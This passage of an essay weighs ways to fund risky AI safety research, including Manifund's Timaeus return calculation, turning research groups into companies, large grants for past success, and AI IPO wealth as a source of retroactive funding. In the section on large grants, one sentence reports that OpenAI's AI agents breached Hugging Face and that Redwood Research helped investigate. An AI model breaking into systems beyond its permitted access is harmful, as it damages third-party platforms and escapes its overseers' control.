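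Manifund also picked the example after seeing how it turned out, and thinks Timaeus may have been the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. If every other regrant had earned nothing, the $5.2 million would have become $7.6 million, a gain of 47%, or $3.9 million after dilution, a loss of 25%. This is too pessimistic, since other regrants presumably did some good and the recent ones have had little time to produce results. But it is closer to what a backer in 2023 could have expected than a 53-fold return is.

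A more serious problem is that the calculation treats later funding as a measure of value. Coefficient Giving's $160 million pays for future work, and the amount depends partly on how much Resolution can use. Tomas, who proved that a popular training method can't distinguish honest reports from pleasing ones, might need only a salary. His early backers would then earn very little by Manifund's measure, even if his theorem redirected a field.

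Experts can also disagree about whether well-funded research helped. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that jobs and funding discourage ambitious AI safety research, and thanked people whose risky projects hadn't worked out. One researcher replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful. The researcher wasn't judging Timaeus, which works in a neighbouring area. But if a large field can attract years of funding and still be judged this way, a big grant isn't enough to establish how valuable an early bet was.

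Developmental interpretability was new and unproven in 2023, but it doesn't seem to have been very unpopular. More than one regrantor supported it, and within months a major funder gave it three times as much as the regrantors had. A project that most funders had rejected would probably have had a harder time raising money. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, says the early money let the team start months sooner. If the later grant would have come anyway, the regrantors deserve credit for those months rather than for a quarter of everything Timaeus raised that year.

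They also gave the money with no promise of repayment. Timaeus is therefore good evidence for giving well-informed people a budget and letting them act quickly, but it doesn't show whether the prospect of a 53-fold return would have led them to make bolder choices.

Manifund hopes donors will use such calculations to decide whose judgement to trust, and plans to publish more of them. A regrantor with a good record could then attract a larger budget without selling anything. But as long as later grants determine the record, the regrantor will do best by anticipating what Coefficient Giving will fund.

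### Turning research groups into companies

Austin Chen of Manifund suggests a simpler way for early backers to share in success. Research groups could become ordinary companies, or public benefit corporations, which commit to a social purpose as well as profit. Small charitable funds would buy shares early. A large funder could later pay the company a prize for good work, or invest at a higher valuation and arrange for early shareholders to sell.

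If Mara set up a company, an investor could buy half of it for $50,000. If the company then won a $300,000 prize, it could pay dividends from the money, and the investor would be entitled to half of them. Courts and accountants already know how to handle shares, so this avoids the legal puzzles that surrounded certificates. Charitable funders can own such shares too. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that Coefficient Giving has promised some of its future equity to the foundation, which pays for bednets.

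Chen accepts that much of the best AI safety work happens in nonprofits, including METR, which tests AI models, and MATS, which trains researchers. Converting them into companies would be difficult, and individual donors can deduct a gift to charity from their taxes but usually not an investment in a company. The company would also pay tax on its profits, so less of each prize would reach the people who took the risk.

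Shareholders also profit from anything the company can sell. If Mara's method made language models more capable, AI companies might pay far more for it than any charity would, whether or not it made the models safer. Her shareholders would then want her to develop the commercial version. Certificates at least tie the investor's payment to what a retroactive funder thinks is good.

Shares don't solve the main problem for research with no customers. Nobody will buy Tomas's theorem, so an investor in his company still depends on the chance that the theorem will be recognized. A shareholder has a claim on everything the company produces, which helps if Tomas's first idea fails and his second succeeds, but makes it harder to reward the person who backed a particular idea.

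### Large grants as a reward for past work

A funder can reward good work without prizes or shares by giving the people who did it a large grant for whatever they do next. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate how its AI agents had breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Resolution's $160 million also went to people with a track record.

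These are still prospective grants, because they pay for future work. But researchers have a reason to aim for good results now if they expect those results to bring them several years of support. If the grant comes with few conditions, it also gives them the security that made scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute more willing to change direction. A group whose unpopular idea succeeded could spend the money on its next unpopular idea without asking permission. Such grants combine the benefits of seed money and a later bonus, at least for people who have succeeded once.

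A later grant does nothing for whoever paid for the first success, unless the researchers paid for it themselves. Mara would still need $50,000, and a backer who provided it would have no share in her later grant. The grant is also worth less to someone who wants to leave research or has already made their one important contribution. And the funder still decides which groups have proved themselves. If it thinks Mara's result is wrong, she won't receive a large grant, just as she wouldn't have sold a certificate.

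### Could new AI wealth pay for a committed buyer?

A shortage of money is becoming a less convincing explanation for the lack of a committed retroactive buyer. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, August 2026) described the giving that might follow if AI companies went public. A month later, Stan reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

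Anthropic went public on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, which would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If donors set aside a thousandth of the $75 billion, or $75 million, for retroactive payments, they could buy 250 results at $300,000 each, the price paid for Mara's.

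Large funders have also shown that they can commit money years ahead. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, would provide $2 billion for malaria work alone in 2027 and 2028. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, has spent nearly two decades measuring what works. To commit to buying unusual alignment results, funders would need similar trust in judges who have no such record.

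Money that depends on AI companies is also risky for a buyer who promises to pay in several years. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely these companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude model and would have guessed higher. After an 80% fall, a buyer who kept a $75 million reserve in AI shares would have only $15 million left to pay investors. Chen also reports a suggestion that a crash might matter less because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That might reassure a foundation, but an investor who had already paid for the research would still want to be repaid. The buyer could remove most of this risk by selling the shares now and holding government bonds until the payment date.

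Donors who made their fortunes at one AI company might also find some results awkward to reward, such as Tomas's theorem if the company uses the training method that the theorem rules out. Many new donors would help unpopular work only if they thought independently, and they may not if they used to work together.

More philanthropic money could also reduce the need for investors. If foundations lower their bar, some ideas they now reject will get ordinary grants, and the rest will tend to be weaker or further from what funders believe. But money can grow much faster than the number of people able to assess proposals. If the few dozen people who make AI safety grants can't read everything, they will turn down more good ideas because nobody had time to understand them. An informed backer could profit from finding those ideas, provided a buyer had promised to look at the results.
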